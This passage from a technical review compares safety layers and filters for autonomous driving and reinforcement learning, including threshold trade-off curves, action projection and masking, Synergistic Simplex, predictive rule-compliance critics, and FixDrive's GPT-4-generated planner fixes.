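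| 2 m | 3 | 85% |
| 3 m | 2 | 60% |
| 4 m | 4 | 55% |

Adding the layer at a threshold of 0 improves both measures, perhaps because some of the violations were crashes that ended the route. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 metre removes seven violations but lowers the share of completed routes by one percentage point. Raising it from 2 to 3 metres removes only one more violation and lowers the share by 25 points. A threshold of 4 metres is worse than 3 on both measures. At 4 metres, the car may be stopping so often that it breaks the rule against holding up traffic.

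That last effect shows up only if the evaluator counts violations of every rule, including those the layer doesn't enforce. With M4PC, for instance, TCP ran fewer stop signs but had more vehicle collisions when it used real perception. The evaluator should also count violations per kilometre, since a car that ends its route early has fewer chances to break rules.

The curve needs enough routes and closely spaced thresholds. With 100 separate routes per setting, the difference between 92% and 85% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Using the same routes at every setting reduces this noise. Widely spaced thresholds can hide a sudden collapse like REDriver's between 0.9 and 1.0.

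The curve of violations against completed routes rules out settings that are worse on both measures and shows how many completed routes are lost with each further reduction in violations. It doesn't determine how many completed routes one violation is worth. SafetyNet's developers accepted a 29.5% rise in passive driving in exchange for far fewer collisions, and a better planner would have given them a different curve.

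### When enforcement need not lower performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that some of this cost is avoidable. They consider an ideal filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system to a state from which it could no longer be sure of staying safe. The main argument has three steps:

1. Everything an agent does through the filter is safe.
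2. The filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the agent can still do whatever the best safe agent would do.
3. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result any safe agent could achieve.

The proof shows that if a learning algorithm normally finds the best behaviour, it will find the best safe behaviour with the filter in place. The rules can still slow the car, because a three-second stop takes three seconds however well the car has learned to drive.

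A filter that also blocks safe actions can make the controller perform worse. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a task of balancing a pole on a cart. When the researchers removed one term from the filter's training, the filter was still valid, but it was more restrictive and the controller performed worse.

Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task it had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. Their strictest filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback, and allowed the action only if the robot could still come to a safe stop. With this filter, the robot never broke a limit in five training runs per task. It earned about as much reward as an unfiltered robot in the first task and more in the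 second. A filter that relied on a network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than with no filter.

The unfiltered robots in the comparison were also discouraged from breaking limits, because doing so ended the episode and cut off their reward. The test also relied on stopping being safe, which is not always true on a road. The proof applies only to agents that train with the filter, so it doesn't cover a driving model that is given a filter after training.

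### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping an agent safe while it learns. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or supplied by a fallback controller. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as M4PC and control barrier functions do. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

Suppose commands range from −4 to 4 m/s², but on an icy road only those from −1 to 1 are safe.

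| Method | If the agent proposes 2 | If the agent proposes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A random value from −1 to 1, or the fallback's command | 0.8 |
| Projection | 1 | 0.8 |
| Masking | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous commands changes even safe proposals, because it shrinks the whole range of commands to fit the safe range. It works only if the two ranges have the same centre. Masking is simpler with a short list of separate actions, since the program removes the unsafe ones.

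The researchers tested the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three methods prevented every violation, whereas the unprotected agents still broke limits after they had finished learning. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. (The figure for masking measures the size of the safe set, so it is not comparable.)

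Krasowski and colleagues say projection's results are weaker because it leaves the system at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions may remain at the next step, and because small numerical errors can make the optimisation problem unsolvable.

These results are a poor guide to choosing a layer for a finished driving model. Neither task included other road users. The drone was rewarded for hovering near a point and penalized slightly for control effort, but not for jerky movement. A random safe command can help an agent explore, but a series of them would alarm a passenger.

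The benchmark also showed that deducting reward during training whenever the safety check intervened gave the best performance and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that without this deduction, projection causes the problem seen with the humanoid robots, where small and large excesses earned the same reward. In the icy-road example, projection changes proposals of 2 and 4 m/s² to 1 m/s². Deducting 0.1 for each m/s² of correction would lower the reward by 0.1 for the first proposal and 0.3 for the second.

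Markgraf and colleagues compared making the projection part of the environment, so that the agent learns only from the results, with making it part of the agent's own network. The loss of information is more harmful inside the network. When a proposal is beyond the limit, moving it slightly closer or farther away doesn't change the output, so the training signal in that direction is zero. With suitable penalties, however, projection inside the network matched or beat projection in the environment in a range of tests.

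*FAITH* (2026) uses no penalty. It trains the filter separately on stored examples that include unsafe and nearly unsafe moments. The controller is trained only on its task, with the filter in place. This avoids a drawback of penalties, which can keep a controller away from a limit even when the best safe behaviour is close to it.

### Letting the safety layer and the planner exchange information

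*Synergistic Simplex* recovers performance by also giving the safety layer the driving model's estimate of the lane boundaries. The older design it builds on makes an emergency stop for any nearby obstacle that the driving model has missed. In the new design, the safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

The researchers tested this in CARLA with an obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's lane. They made the driving model behave as if the obstacle were not there.

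| Version | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With the older safety layer | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information added | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No version hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. The milder response to these obstacles accounts for the extra completed routes, but the car still took over 40% longer than it did without a safety layer. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the model alone hit it every time. Both safety layers prevented all of these collisions, but the car never completed the route, partly because the test ended as soon as it stopped.

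Information can also go the other way. In the nuPlan test, the safety layer sent its constraints to the planner, and 29 of 39 runs succeeded. There is no figure for the same planner without this link, so we can't tell how much the link contributed. The researchers did not test the two links together because the CARLA model couldn't accept constraints.

*Synergistic Simplex* proves that a safety layer can use information from a neural network and keep its original guarantee if the lane detector works and neither it nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. If both detectors fail, the risk is higher than with the older layer. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time unless the safety layer steps in, and a lane error disables the new layer half the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is then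 60% with no layer, 20% with the older one and 40% with the new one. The risk in this invented example is double that of the older layer, though the paper calls it "marginally higher".

How often the lane and obstacle estimates fail together is therefore crucial. In the CARLA test, both came from one end-to-end model using the same cameras and laser scanner. Neither estimate feeds into the other, so the design meets the formal condition, but glare or a deliberate attack could corrupt both at once.

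### Steering away from violations early

Some violations become unavoidable before they appear in the plan. Suppose a car that plans two seconds ahead is overtaking a long lorry while approaching a no-overtaking sign. Each plan is lawful until the sign falls within those two seconds, and by then the car may have no room to return to the right-hand lane.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from a given state. The reward is based on the robustness value of a traffic rule, plus a bonus for progress. A conventional planner then generates possible trajectories and includes the critic's estimates in its cost function. Like T4PC, this method influences the driving before any check, but here the planner still chooses the trajectory.

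On recorded German motorway traffic with added signs, the critic began to score the left lane lower about 70 metres before a sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that used the robustness value directly. At 15 m/s, this gives the car an extra 1.3 seconds to change lanes. However, the planner could detect signs only within 50 metres, while the critic received their distance from up to 100 metres away, so some of the improvement may come from the longer range.

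The critic was less reliable on the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, which depends on how several vehicles interact. Huang and colleagues present maps of the critic's estimates and training curves but don't count violations, so the benefit on the road is unknown. Since the critic only changes costs, a developer who needs a guarantee would still have to check the chosen plan.

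### Rewriting the strategy after a violation

FixDrive, from the group behind REDriver, corrects the planner between journeys. It searches a driving log for the violation and for an earlier near miss, the first moment when the robustness value fell below a threshold. It then sends a GPT-4 model the rule, the planner's settings and images of both moments. The model writes a short script that changes the settings in similar situations, such as keeping a larger gap when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. A person can read the script before using it. Each script costs about 8 cents and takes less than 15 minutes to produce.

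Sun and colleagues used eight scenes in which Apollo broke a rule, crashed or got stuck in at least 80% of runs. They generated 20 scripts for each scene, and between 15% and 100% of these solved the problem. REDriver fully solved two scenes, helped in two and made no difference to the pass rate in four. In one of those four, Apollo wrongly predicted that another car would not be in its way, and REDriver could not reverse Apollo's decision not to yield.

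With all 22 successful scripts applied to 269 standard Apollo scenarios, the number of completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The cars' minimum distance from obstacles increased slightly, and they spent less time stopped. On one of the three maps, the average stop time fell from 14 to 6 seconds, though estimated energy use rose by a third.

Safety and progress could improve together because Apollo's original settings were poor for both. Apollo sometimes got so close to a stationary vehicle that it had no room to steer round, so a larger gap was safer and faster. A planner with better settings would gain less. The results from the standard scenarios cover only accidents and completed journeys, so they don't show whether the scripts reduced traffic violations outside the original eight scenes.

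Of the seven near-miss thresholds tested, only a threshold of 15 led to a working script in all eight scenes. The threshold controls which moment the language model analyses, not how strictly the car obeys the rule, so these results don't show the effect of stricter compliance. The scripts carry no guarantee, and Sun and colleagues test each one in simulation before relying on it.
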